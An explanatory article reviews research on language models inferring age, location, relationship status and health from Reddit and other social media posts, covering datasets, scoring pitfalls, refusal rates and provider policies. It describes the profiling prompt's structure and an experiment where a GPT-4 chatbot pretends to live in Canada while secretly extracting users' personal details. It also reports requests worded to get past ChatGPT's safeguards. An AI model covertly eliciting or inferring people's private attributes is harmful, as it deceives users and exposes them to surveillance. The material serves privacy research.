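# Inferring age, health diagnoses and family situation from social media text with language models

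## What it means to infer a personal attribute from text

Attribute inference means working out a fact about a person from text they wrote, whether or not the text states it. Researchers call such a fact a personal attribute, and it can be the writer's age, sex, home city or diagnosed illness, or whether they have a partner or children. Researchers were doing this before chatbots existed, in a field called author profiling. They collect texts from writers whose age or sex they already know, then train a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) to predict the same trait for other writers. Between 2013 and 2018, an annual competition called PAN supplied much of the labelled text, often tweets, usually labelled only for gender and age.

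Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, removed most of that work. They have learned from a large part of the internet, so nobody needs to train one for a particular trait. A person can paste in some posts and ask how old the writer is. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Reddit comments, and researchers still reuse its examples.

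### Memorization, disclosure and inference

A model can state a true fact about a stranger because it memorized the fact, because the stranger disclosed it in the text being analyzed, or because that text implies it. People often confuse these cases, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

A language model learns by predicting text, and during training it can memorize some passages, especially rare or repeated ones, well enough to reproduce them word for word. *SynthPAI* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues) gives the toy example of a training text that mentions where a Mr. Bud lives. When someone types "Mr. Bud lives", the model fills in the address. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) calls retrieving such text "extraction" and describes how an earlier team extracted hundreds of passages, some with names and contact details, from GPT-2, a model from 2019.

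In self-disclosure, the writer states the attribute outright ("I was diagnosed with ADHD"). A human or machine reader needs no prior knowledge of the person and only has to find the sentence, though this is harder than it sounds when the sentence is in one comment out of several thousand.

To infer a personal attribute, a reader combines what the writer said with outside knowledge and arrives at something the writer never wrote and may never have meant to reveal. Staab and colleagues point out that memorization can only expose what was in the training data, while inference works on any text that someone gives the model. This includes posts written after the model was trained. Deleting a person's data from a training set therefore gives no protection against a stranger who gives the model that person's posts.

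Even specialists confuse memorization with inference. A model that produces someone's correct email address hasn't necessarily memorized it, because it may have inferred the address from the prompt. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for memorization in 32 languages by giving models the text that came just before an email address or phone number in the training data. The largest model completed about 1% of the email addresses. The researchers then measured how much of each address the prompt already contained, using the longest run of characters the two shared. This averaged 90% of the address when the model succeeded and 50% when it failed. A name and an employer are often enough to guess an address of the form firstname.lastname, and many of the "leaked" phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two.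 When the researchers kept only prompts with few such hints, the success rate fell to nearly zero. That result may not hold for larger models, which tend to memorize more. The models tested had at most 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), which is small for 2026.

Auditing what a model associates with a name is related to inferring attributes from a person's posts, but it measures something different. When the prompt contains only a name, the model can draw only on its training data or on what the name suggests. Staufer and Morehouse (2026) conducted such an audit in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, and 72% of their participants wanted control over the associations models made with their names.

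Definitions of inference differ on whether it includes extracting facts that a user has stated. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes a system that first extracts these facts and then derives further conclusions from them, and it counts only the conclusions as inferences. The paper notes that much earlier work uses the word for both steps. Under this broader definition, some of the correct answers behind a headline score will be facts that the writer stated. In the Reddit experiment of Staab and colleagues, roughly a quarter of the answers were stated facts.

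A fact inferred from text can harm a person as much as one stated outright. KC and colleagues imagine a cancer survivor who uses a chatbot to help fill in an insurance form. The drafted answers never mention cancer, but they mention regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk.

Privacy researchers have mostly studied other problems. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, gathered 1,322 papers on privacy in modern machine learning from the 2016–2025 proceedings of eight leading conferences (three on computer security, three on machine learning and two on language processing). They used GPT-4.1 to sort the papers into five types of privacy incident. Leakage of training data accounted for 48.4% of the papers, and exposure of users' chats, including cryptographic work to prevent it, accounted for 43.6%.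 Indirect attribute inference, where a model deduces things like age or location from available data, accounted for 5.8%, or about 77 papers.

Even that small share overstates the work on language models reading posts. The category includes locating photographs, and Mireshghallah and Li say that a significant part of it predates large language models. The category's name can also mislead, because they count "attribute inference attacks", an older term for recovering facts about people in a model's training data, as training-data leakage. On the other hand, the eight conferences exclude medical journals and the specialist meetings on author profiling, so the figure reflects the priorities of mainstream computer science rather than the whole literature. The sorting was 96% accurate on a check of 50 papers, and an error rate of that size could noticeably change a 5.8% category. The basic finding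 still holds because the two biggest categories are so far ahead.

### What gives a writer away

The simplest clue is an outright statement, such as "I am 19 years old", which Staab and colleagues gave as an example to the people who labelled their data. A reader still has to check that the writer means it and is talking about themselves, and has to know when they wrote it.

Other clues work only for a reader who knows something about the world. In the best-known example, a commuter complains about a nasty intersection and adds, "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". A hook turn is a turn across the road from the outermost lane instead of the innermost one. Few places allow cars to make one, but Melbourne does, to keep the middle of the road clear for trams. The word "commute" suggests a resident rather than a tourist, so GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, answered Melbourne.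 That answer is very likely right, but not certain, since cyclists make hook turns in many cities and the comment doesn't mention a car.

People tend to reveal their family situation in the same way. Someone who writes "My wife and I are having our second child in April" is announcing a pregnancy, but also reveals that they are married and already have a child. In another example, which requires more local knowledge, a Swiss student mentions the "obligatory RS" before university. RS is the army's recruit school, which is compulsory in Switzerland only for men, so the student is almost certainly male.

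A post's style and vocabulary can suggest where the writer is from even when its subject does not. One comment about giving up seats to soldiers uses the particles "la" and "leh" and the word "kaypoh" (a busybody), all from Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Malaysians use much of the same vocabulary, but a remark about the days when "we" were still part of Malaysia shows that the writer is Singaporean. In real posts, wording and content usually support the same inference, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which of them led to the guess.

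These people are fictional. To protect the real Reddit users, the researchers published only synthetic comments closely modelled on those in their data.

### One clue about age, worked through

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, present the hook-turn sentence and two others as a single blog post. In one of the two, the writer is furious at the price of "34d", a bra size, which suggests a woman. The other reads, "I remember watching Twin Peaks after coming home from school". They conclude that the writer is a woman in Melbourne, aged 45 to 50.

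The age can be calculated from the dates of *Twin Peaks*, an American television series that first ran from 8 April 1990 to 10 June 1991. If the writer was at secondary school, aged 13 to 17, when that run ended, she was born between June 1973 and June 1978. She would have been 45 to 50 in December 2023, which matches the published answer, and would be 48 to 53 in December 2026.

Each step of the inference depends on an assumption that isn't in the sentence. The writer mentions school, but she could have been a ten-year-old whose parents let her watch the series. She might have watched the first episode and stopped before the last. The series also returned for a third season in May 2017, so the writer could be much younger and remembering that season instead. The table shows how each assumption affects the answer.

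| Assumption about the writer | Age in December 2014 | Age in December 2023 | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–17 when the original run ended | 36–41 | 45–50 | 48–53 |
| 13–17 at any time during the original run | 36–42 | 45–51 | 48–54 |
| 10–18 at any time during the original run | 33–43 | 42–52 | 45–55 |
| 13–17 when the third season began in 2017 | impossible | 19–24 | 22–27 |

If the writer posted in 2014, she can't have meant the 2017 season, which rules out the younger ages. The date of the post also determines how old she was when she wrote it, which is what Staab and colleagues asked their models to infer. Her age today is a different question, so 36 to 41 when she posted and 48 to 53 today can both be correct answers from the same sentence.

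Some clues depend even more on the post's date. Someone who wrote "I am 19 years old" in December 2014 is now about 31, but without a date the statement is almost no help in estimating current age. The *Twin Peaks* remark refers to a broadcast, so it points to roughly the same birth years whenever she made it, although she may have seen the show later through repeats, video tapes or a late foreign broadcast. A careful estimate of current age is therefore a range, given with the date for which it holds.

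### Who is asking, and how to score the answer

Security researchers call the person who attempts such an inference the adversary, whatever their motives. Staab and colleagues define an adversary who has a collection of texts sorted by author, such as comments copied from a public forum, and access to an off-the-shelf model. The adversary puts one author's texts between a fixed opening and a fixed closing instruction, sends the result to the model, and receives a list of pairs such as "location: Melbourne" and "age: 47". They don't train a model, and they need neither examples with known answers nor the author's name. Chen and colleagues instead study a stranger who starts with a person's name and employer and searches the web for the rest.

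Researchers measure how well a model infers an attribute by comparing its guesses with the ground truth, the value they take as correct. Accuracy is the share of guesses that match it. Many experiments let the model give several ranked guesses. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first guess, while top-3 accuracy gives credit if any of the first three is right.

Researchers have to choose what counts as a match. For a single age, Staab and colleagues accept a guess within five years of the truth. When both the guess and the truth are ranges, they divide the length of the overlap by the length of the shorter range and require at least 0.75. This rule can be strict enough that an answer to the *Twin Peaks* question that was right in December 2023 fails three years later. The two ranges, 45–50 and 48–53, share two years out of five, which gives 0.4.

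Accuracy can also make a method look much better than it is when the attribute is rare. In an invented set of 1,000 accounts, 50 owners have an ADHD diagnosis. A model flags 60 accounts and is right about 30 of them. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 30 of 60, or 50%. Its recall, the share of real cases that it finds, is 30 of 50, or 60%. Its accuracy is 95%, because it also correctly does not flag 920 people without a diagnosis. A program that flags nobody is also 95% accurate. This is why the base rate, meaning how common the attribute is in the group, matters so much for diagnoses.

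All of these measures depend on the accuracy of the ground truth. The ground truth is sometimes a verified fact, such as an entry in a medical record, but often it is the opinion of a person who read the same posts, as in the Reddit experiment. In that case, a score of 85% means that the model agreed with that person 85% of the time. Both can make the same mistake. If both assume that the woman from Melbourne watched *Twin Peaks* in 1991, when she actually saw it on a borrowed tape in 2003, the model's wrong estimate of her age counts as correct.

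## The PersonalReddit experiment: guessing eight attributes from Reddit comments

*Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender* (Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni, 2002) used simple features of vocabulary and grammar to predict whether a man or a woman had written a formal document, and was right about 80% of the time. For the next 15 years, author profiling used much the same method on blogs and tweets instead of formal prose. From 2013, PAN ran a yearly author profiling contest in which teams submitted software and the organizers tested it on writers who were not in the training data. Teams predicted gender every year and age in each of the first four years. They counted words, character sequences, punctuation marks, slang and emoticons. The winners mostly fed these counts to support vector machines, classifiers that find the boundary that best separates two groups of examples.

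In 2013 PAN relied on the ages users gave. Rosso, Potthast and colleagues recall in *Evolution of the PAN Lab on Digital Text Forensics* that the organizers then couldn't tell whether a classifier had made a mistake or the profile was fake. From 2014 they looked for people whose public LinkedIn page linked to a blog or Twitter account, and often estimated age from the year the person began a degree. The best accuracy for age in English was 83.8%, on Twitter in 2015, with four age bands. Accuracy was much lower in 2016, when teams trained on tweets and then profiled other kinds of writing, with five age bands. Rangel, Rosso and colleagues (2016) report in *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016* that the best team correctly classified 59% of 78 English bloggers but only 39% of 348 people writing on other social media, where random guessing scored 21%. Each new attribute also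 needed its own set of labelled writers, so a classifier trained on age and gender couldn't predict whether someone was married.

### Building the dataset

Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich wanted to test more attributes than PAN had, on ordinary online comments. They began with more than a billion Reddit comments from 2012 to early 2016. They asked GPT-4 to suggest subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) popular with people who share some attribute, then narrowed the suggestions by hand to 381, including r/houston, r/Nursing, r/AskOldPeople, r/BabyBumps and r/divorce. That left about 50 million comments by 1.6 million users, from which they drew profiles at random to label. The finished dataset, PersonalReddit, has 520 profiles and 5,814 comments, about 11 per person. Many profiles hold five comments or fewer, and the longest fill about four and a half pages.

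Two of the researchers read the profiles and filled in whatever they could of eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, relationship status, education, occupation and income. This took about 112 hours and produced 1,184 labels. They rated each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and from 1 to 5 for how hard it had been to find. Hardness 1 means that the writer stated the fact, hardness 2 that it follows directly from what they wrote, and hardness 3 that it takes some thought. At 4 and 5 the labellers could use a search engine. In one of the paper's invented examples, a man from Ohio remembers watching the 1969 moon landing after school. If he adds that he was six, his age is a hardness 2 label. If he says that he was in first grade, it is hardness 3, because the reader has to know how old first graders are. (The landing was on a Sunday in July, so a sceptical reader might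 doubt him anyway.)

The labellers could see which subreddit each comment came from, while the models got only the comments and their dates. The labellers needed the subreddit's name to decide 51 of the labels.

### What the models got right

Staab and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all current in 2023 and now several generations old. They scored only the 1,066 labels for which the labeller had been at least "quite certain". The June 2023 version of GPT-4 did best, guessing 85.5% of these labels correctly on its first try.

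| Attribute | Labels scored | GPT-4, top-1 accuracy | Share of all labels with hardness 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% | 75% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% | 82% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% | 89% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% | 57% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% | 62% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% | 91% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% | 83% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% | 70% |

The average depends heavily on the mix of attributes. Sex, which has two possible answers, accounts for a quarter of the scored labels, and without it GPT-4's accuracy would be 81%. The location result is more impressive because the model had to name the place instead of picking from a list. The income result is based on only 40 labels, and GPT-4 tended to guess "low income" where the labellers had written "no income".

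GPT-4 reached 95.2% accuracy with three guesses, but this figure is less useful than it looks. One attribute had only two options, so three guesses were enough to cover both, and relationship status had only four. Together, these two attributes make up 42% of the scored labels.

The five-year margin applied when the label and the guess were both single ages, and the overlap rule applied when both were ranges. If the label was a range, such as 25–35, a single guess had to fall inside it. But if the label was 27 and the model answered "25–30", the researchers marked the answer "less precise" and gave it no credit in the main score. A model could therefore score higher by naming one age than by giving a range that reflected its uncertainty. The five-year margin is also generous on a site with so many young users, since always answering "25" would be correct for everyone from 20 to 30.

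Accuracy generally fell as labels got harder, but GPT-4 did better at hardness 4 than at hardness 3. Labels at hardness 4 often depend on local knowledge, such as the name of a drink, which a person has to look up but GPT-4 had learned in training. More surprisingly, GPT-4 also missed some facts that users had stated, getting only 85% of the hardness 1 labels right across age, location, occupation, place of birth and income. Some of these errors may come from users whose lives changed between comments. For example, a user might state their age as 17 in 2012 and 19 in 2014, or move from a factory job to an office job.

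Bigger models guessed more accurately. The smallest version of Llama 2, Meta's freely downloadable model, has 7 billion parameters and got 51% of the attributes right, while the 70-billion-parameter version got 66%.

Old Reddit comments are common in training data, so the researchers also checked whether the models had memorized the ones used in the experiment. They gave models the beginnings of 720 of the longer comments and asked for the rest. The few continuations that came close to the original were widely copied text, such as well-known jokes and web addresses. The researchers could not run this check on the Claude models because they lacked suitable access.

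Another side experiment hints at what GPT-4 was relying on instead. The researchers gave it census entries such as district, income and job for 1,000 foreign-born New Yorkers, and asked it to guess another entry. For place of birth, income and sex, it did almost as well as classifiers trained on about 100,000 such records. It had evidently learned a good deal about who lives where and what they earn, which helps when a comment only partly reveals an attribute.

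The paper's estimates of time and cost attracted a lot of attention. GPT-4 processed all 520 profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20. The human labelling would have cost roughly $2,250 at $20 an hour. These figures are the basis for the claims that the model was 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. The speed difference is partly due to the researchers sending eight requests at a time. With one request at a time, GPT-4 was about 30 times as fast as a person. The humans also spent time rating certainty and hardness, which a stalker or an advertiser wouldn't need to do. The cost claim is stronger. GPT-4 cost about 4 cents per profile and a person about $4.30, and OpenAI soon announced newer versions of GPT-4 at a third of the price.

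### A chatbot that steers the conversation

Someone who can't learn enough from a person's old posts could try talking to them. Staab and colleagues considered it unethical to test this on real people, so they used GPT-4 for both sides of the conversation. One copy acted as a friendly chatbot whose hidden task was to find out the user's age, sex and place of residence. Before each reply, it wrote a private note on the information gathered so far and what its next question should bring out. The other copy played one of 20 invented users and was instructed not to state these facts outright.

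In one conversation, the user is a 31-year-old software engineer in Zurich. The chatbot pretends to live in Canada and chats about programming in cold weather, then about winter traditions and festive events. The user mentions alpine peaks, a driveway under a foot of snow and, eventually, Christmas markets with fondue and Glühwein. By then the chatbot has written in its notes that he lives in a mountainous part of Europe. Its reasoning about his sex is much weaker, because it treats shovelling snow and saying "mate" as signs of a man.

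Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex, where random guessing would score about 50%. Each of the chatbot's figures is 26 to 30 points lower than GPT-4's on the Reddit comments, so the paper's claim that the results are similar is hard to accept.

It isn't clear whether real people would reveal more or less than the simulated users. Many would volunteer facts that the simulated users were trying to hide. But the simulated users were told to give answers that "strongly reflect your profile", and the same model, with the same stereotypes, both wrote the hints and interpreted them. The experiment does show that GPT-4 could pursue a hidden task throughout a casual chat. I would give the 59.2% very little weight as a measure of the danger to actual chatbot users.

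### How far the result carries

The ground truth is the labellers' reading of the comments, so GPT-4 was marked wrong whenever it was right and the labeller was wrong. To test the labels, the researchers labelled about a quarter of the dataset twice. The two labellers agreed on 222 of 246 labels, or 90%, and only seven of the disagreements were serious, such as "in a relationship" versus "no relation". GPT-4 was right on 92.7% of the labels they agreed on. Some of its apparent mistakes were therefore probably labelling errors, although labels that two people agree on also tend to be easier.

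It matters more that GPT-4 was scored only on the attributes the labellers could fill in. They filled in 28% of the 4,160 possible entries (eight attributes for each of 520 people) and found an age for only 149 people. The 78.3% score for age therefore means that GPT-4 can usually work out someone's age when a careful reader can, not that it can tell the age of 78% of Reddit users. The score also includes no penalty for a confident guess about a person whose comments reveal nothing, which is the error most likely to hurt someone.

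Most of the labels were also easy. The labellers rated 872 of the 1,184 (74%) at hardness 1 or 2. For relationship status, they gave those ratings to 150 of 168 labels, because married people tend to mention a husband or wife. GPT-4's 91.5% on that attribute mostly measures its reading comprehension, since only 18 labels required more than that.

The choice of subreddits also made the attributes easier to guess. The list included r/marriage, r/weddingplanning and r/relationship_advice, and the models saw what people write there, though not the subreddit names. *Hidden Signals in Language* (Agarwalla and Sayer, 2026) confirms that the forum makes a difference. The study trained small classifiers on Reddit comments by people who had declared their own traits. It measured the improvement over always guessing the most common answer, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.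 For whether a writer was under 25, the improvement was 0.26 in r/ftm, a forum for trans men, and 0.15 in r/vegan. Both forums had looked promising in earlier runs, so the improvement may well be smaller in a typical forum.

The eight attributes did not include health, so PersonalReddit provides no evidence about diagnoses. They also did not include whether someone had children, even though the subreddits included r/Parenting and r/daddit. The only options for relationship status were no relation, in a relation, married and divorced, so none was correct for a widow.

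Staab and colleagues also tested GPT-4's guesses of sex against labels they had not made themselves. They gave it 100 tweets from each of 1,900 people in PAN's 2018 dataset, and it correctly identified the sex of 90.2% of them without any training for the task. This is a large improvement on the 82.2% that the best team's specialized classifier reached in the 2018 contest, though on a different sample. It is nearly 8 points lower than GPT-4's result for sex on PersonalReddit, which is roughly what one would expect, since nobody had picked the Twitter users for their revealing comments.

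The closest thing to a check on family situation is *RedDust* (Tigunova, Yates and colleagues, 2020), an older study that didn't involve a chatbot. It labelled over 300,000 Reddit users for one or more of five traits by searching for self-disclosures. Phrases such as "I am divorced" or "my wife" were used to label 11,770 people as single or partnered. The researchers then removed the posts that had supplied the labels and trained classifiers on the rest. The best one, a neural network, was right 82% of the time. This tests inference more strictly than most of PersonalReddit does, because the plainest statements were removed, and it suggests that people leave traces of their relationship status throughout their other posts.

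RedDust's labels also have problems. Three people checked a sample of 50 family-status labels and rejected seven. In one case, the search had counted the phrase "partner in crime" as a mention of a romantic partner.

Simple classifiers remain competitive when there are enough labelled users. *On the Inference of Sociodemographics on Reddit* (2025), which also uses self-declarations as ground truth, recommends Naive Bayes, a decades-old method that treats features as independent and adds up the evidence from each.

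### Why a newer model scored 41% on age

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a year after GPT-4, did far worse on age in a test by Yu, Símon and Wilson, published in *The Neighborhood* (2026), where it was right 41% of the time. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled posts, was right 66% of the time. On gender, GPT-4o scored 76% and RoBERTa 72%.

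The biggest difference from PersonalReddit is probably the text given to the model. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o one Reddit post at a time from RedDust, whereas GPT-4 was given everything in a person's profile. PersonalReddit also kept an age only if a human had found it in those comments. A RedDust age can come from a different post, so a complaint about a graphics card might be labeled "22" even if nothing in it suggests that age. RedDust also calculates age as of the user's latest comment, so the label can be several years too high for an old post.

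The scoring also differed, because GPT-4o had to choose among five age bands: under 19, 19–26, 27–45, 46–65, and 66 or over. This method penalized small errors that crossed a boundary but not large errors within a wide band.

| True age | Guess | Within five years (PersonalReddit) | Same band (RedDust test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 27 | right | wrong |
| 18 | 22 | right | wrong |
| 28 | 44 | wrong | right |

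RoBERTa had an advantage because it had trained on about 3,000 posts with the same kind of labels and the same bands, so it could learn which bands were common. GPT-4o got only the list of bands and had to reply with only a label, while GPT-4 had been told to reason before answering. Yu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o's wrong answers were often closer to the right band than RoBERTa's. GPT-4o was tested on just 100 posts, but the resulting margin of error of about 10 points is too small to explain a 25-point gap.

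Yu and colleagues ran this preliminary test to choose a model for a study of 262 people recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The participants spent at least five minutes on an imitation social network filled with machine-written posts, and 218 of them then received a report of what GPT-4o had inferred about them. Its guesses matched their Prolific records for 78% on gender and 43% on age, and its age guesses tended to be too young.

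These records are better ground truth than a stranger's reading of someone's comments, but five minutes of activity gives a model little information, and some participants had deliberately entered false information. The paper attributes the improvement in guesses since the preliminary test to likes and follows, but a rise from 41% to 43%, with different people on a different platform, is no evidence that they helped.

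The 78% from PersonalReddit is the better guide to what a model of that period could infer about somebody who has spent years mentioning school, work and anniversaries, while the 41% is the better guide for somebody who has posted once. Collecting the posts has since become easier. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) reports that models with web access, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3, could take only a username on X, fetch the account's content and infer the owner's demographics with moderate to high accuracy.

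## How the question is put to the model, and when models refuse

The prompt that Staab and colleagues wrote in 2023 is still in use. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, used it on newer models and expressed its structure as a formula, which in plain notation is:

P(t) = opening + F(t) + closing

Here t is the text one person wrote, F puts it into a standard layout, and the plus signs join the pieces end to end. The opening and closing of the prompt stay the same for everyone, so a short program can work through thousands of people by swapping in new posts. Keeping them the same also excludes outside information about a particular person, such as the result of a database search, so a right answer has to come from the posts and what the model learned in training.

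### What each part is for

The prompt gives the model the role of an expert investigator experienced in online profiling, presumably so that it looks for clues instead of summarizing the comments or replying to them. Staab and colleagues didn't test whether the role helps. They ran the Claude models and one of Google's without it because they couldn't set a role for those models, but those models differ from GPT-4 in too many other ways for a useful comparison.

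The prompt then presents the task as a guessing game, probably to show the model that an uncertain answer is acceptable. Otherwise, the model might reply that the comments don't mention the writer's age. The comments follow, each with its date.

The prompt ends with an instruction to reason step by step before answering. This mattered in 2023 because models did little reasoning that they didn't write down, whereas many newer ones reason first without being asked. The written reasoning also lets a human reader see which clues the model cited, though these aren't always what produced the guess. Nobody ran the Reddit test without this instruction. The closest comparison is the test on PAN's tweets, where the researchers assigned no role and asked only for the answer, and GPT-4 still got the writer's sex right 90.2% of the time. Written reasoning is evidently not essential for inferring sex,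 but it probably matters more for an age that has to be calculated from the dates of a television series.

The model also has to give three ranked guesses for each attribute. This is the only part of the prompt whose effect is easy to see, because the researchers scored the guesses separately. On income, GPT-4's weakest attribute, accuracy rose to 87% when they also counted its second guess. The ranking doesn't show how probable each guess is, because a model's top answer comes first whether the evidence for it is overwhelming or only slightly better than for the next one.

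For sex, relationship status, education and income, the prompt lists the permitted answers to match the labels. No list includes "can't tell", so the model has to assign a relationship status even to someone who has only written about graphics cards. Such baseless answers are not counted in the published scores, but in practice they would appear alongside well-founded ones in the same format.

The last part of the prompt sets the answer format, with the attribute's name, the reasoning and the guesses each on its own line so that a program can read them. In 2023, every model except GPT-4 often failed to follow this format. The researchers had GPT-4 fix the formatting and read the remaining failures themselves, so the weaker models' published scores are probably higher than they would have been with a fully automated process.

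The wording of a prompt can change the results considerably, at least on the related task of identifying who wrote a text. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) compared four prompts asking models to describe each author's style, and the models then used the descriptions to attribute texts. The "discriminative" prompt was best or joint best with all three models, at 26.6% accuracy for one and 33.3% for the other two. A prompt focused on linguistic features generally did worst. The plain baseline prompt often matched the best one, though, so elaborate instructions don't necessarily work better than simple ones. No single wording of the attribution question was best throughout. An accuracy figure therefore applies to a particular combination of model and prompt.

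### All at once, one at a time, or an agent

Staab and colleagues asked for all the attributes of a Reddit user in one request. This takes less computation than separate requests because the model reads the posts only once, and one attribute can help the model infer another. For example, a writer in the first year of university is probably about 19. Mistakes can also carry over, so a model that wrongly decides someone is retired is likely to guess too high an age. The researchers capped each answer at 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves an average of 75 per attribute for both the reasoning and the guesses if the model covers all eight.

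Asking about each attribute in a separate request lets the model use its whole answer for one question, but it has to process the same posts eight times. Staab and colleagues used separate requests in their tests on tweets and census records. Those tests used different material, so they can't show which approach is more accurate.

An agent, meaning a model that works in many steps and uses tools, can decide what to look for. The chatbot that steered conversations was an early step in this direction because it chose its own questions, although the researchers had fixed the three attributes it tried to infer. An agent without a fixed list might find a custody dispute or a fertility treatment that nobody had thought to ask about. Such an agent is also harder to evaluate, because a researcher can calculate its precision by checking whether the facts it reported are true, but can't calculate its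 recall without a complete list of the facts it could have found.

### How the wording changes the right answer

Suppose someone wrote in March 2014, "I'm 27, my boyfriend and I moved in together last month, and I'm pretty sure I have ADHD." Several questions about this text sound alike but have different answers.

| Question | Best answer from this post |
|---|---|
| How old was the writer when posting? | 27 |
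| How old is the writer in December 2026? | 39 or 40 |
| Was the writer married when posting? | Almost certainly not |
| Did the writer live with a partner when posting? | Yes |
| Had a doctor diagnosed the writer with ADHD? | Unknown, probably not |
| Did the writer suspect they had ADHD? | Yes |

Staab and colleagues wanted the writer's age when posting, but their moon-landing example shows how easily this gets mixed up with the writer's current age. The man who was six in 1969 is labeled "60 years", which is right for 2023, when they published the example. If he had posted in December 2014, like the real users in their data, he would have been 51 or 52. A model that correctly gave his age when writing would miss the label by more than the five years allowed. In the chatbot experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by telling both sides to assume the year was 2023.

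The person in the table and someone who started dating last week both count as "in relation" under the four options for relationship status. A researcher who wants to know whether someone shares a household would have to ask that separately.

Time also complicates relationship status. The guide for human labellers describes a user who is filing for divorce in 2012 and posts about something unrelated in 2014. It recommends the label "married", with a question mark. A model prompted for the "current relationship status" could reasonably answer "divorced", because most people who file for divorce complete it within two years, but that answer would be marked wrong.

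The wording of the question matters even more for health. A model asked whether someone "has depression" could answer yes based on a doctor's diagnosis, the writer's own suspicion or just a run of gloomy posts. Only the first is a diagnosis, but the answer doesn't show which one the model used.

### What models refuse

In the 2023 Reddit experiment, Meta's and OpenAI's models refused no requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8%, and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of the requests that Google's models refused contained comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a safety filter for that content rather than for profiling. If so, those refusals would not have protected people who wrote about ordinary subjects.

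OpenAI now states in *Privacy designed with intelligence* that it trains its models to decline some requests for private information about individuals, even if the information is public. This most obviously covers requests to look someone up, but when a user pastes in posts and asks for an inference, the model doesn't need to look anything up.

Newer models appear to have answered most requests to infer personal attributes. Yan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, on synthetic comments published by Staab and colleagues. GPT-4o inferred 71% of the attributes correctly and Gemini 68%. A refusal can't count as a correct answer, so GPT-4o refused at most 29% of the time and Gemini at most 32%. The true rates are probably much lower, because GPT-4 had scored 74% on the same comments in a slightly different test, and its errors were mostly wrong guesses. These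 results don't show how the models of December 2026 behave.

Yan and colleagues also separate full refusals from replies that begin with a refusal but may still make the inference. Counting both as refusals would overstate how well people are protected. The researchers calculate that an attacker who guessed at random whenever a model refused would still be right about 14% of the time across the attributes tested.

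*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) is the broadest recent test, and covers surveillance in general. Between March and May 2026, Hussain and Vincent sent ChatGPT 110 requests through the public website without logging in. The requests covered seven areas, including camera networks, disinformation and the inference of private attributes. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 requests in plain language (60%). The other 55 were worded to get around its safeguards, and it helped with 40 of them, for a total of 73 out of 110 (66.4%). It helped with 11 of the 16 requests about inferring private attributes (68.8%).

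The researchers wrote the requests themselves and adjusted them after trying early versions on ChatGPT, so these percentages don't estimate how often it helps would-be spies. One person judged all the answers, although two AI models agreed with that person on 84.5% to 95.5% of them, depending on the model and its instructions. More importantly, most of the requests asked how to build or run a surveillance system. A model might explain how to detect financial distress from email records but refuse to say whether a particular person is in debt, or the reverse. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT often treated surveillance as an ordinary technical topic, but we can't infer much from it about what happens when someone pastes in a neighbour's posts.

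A single refusal is also weak evidence of how a model usually responds. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) examined requests to transform images of people in ways that involved sensitive attributes. GPT refused more often than Gemini, but less consistently when the researchers repeated the same request. GPT's refusal rates also differed between requests involving gay and straight identities. If models handle text requests similarly, a person who tests a chatbot once on their own posts could easily get the wrong impression.

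### The providers' rules on profiling

A provider can forbid a use that its model doesn't refuse, and can suspend the accounts of customers who break the rule. OpenAI has the most explicit rule on inference. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to profile people's private or sensitive information without those people's authorization. They also ban classifying individuals by social behaviour or personal traits, and give "inferring sensitive attributes" as an example. This second ban makes no exception for consent. Read literally, it would stop people from asking ChatGPT what their own posts reveal about their health, though OpenAI probably didn't intend this. The company can approve exceptions for specific partners.

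Anthropic's rules depend more on purpose. Its *Usage Policy* forbids combining personal data from several sources into profiles for sale or disclosure without the person's knowledge and agreement, if this serves another prohibited use. It also forbids tracking people's online activities without consent, including by analyzing data already collected. Customers may not unmask pseudonymous people or compile dossiers to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. The section on surveillance allows for uses such as analysis that people have agreed to, authorized security research, content moderation and journalism.

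None of this mentions inferring age or marital status from posts, so a lot depends on whether reading someone's history once counts as tracking. Anthropic was clearer about agents. In a December 2025 copy of *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, it ruled out using them to build profiles based on protected attributes, sensitive characteristics or "personal circumstances". Family situation seems to fall under the last of these.

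Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the least specific. It bars users from tracking or monitoring people without their consent and from using personal data without legally required consent, but it doesn't mention inferring attributes. Google may allow exceptions for educational or scientific work, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

### Should a model refuse?

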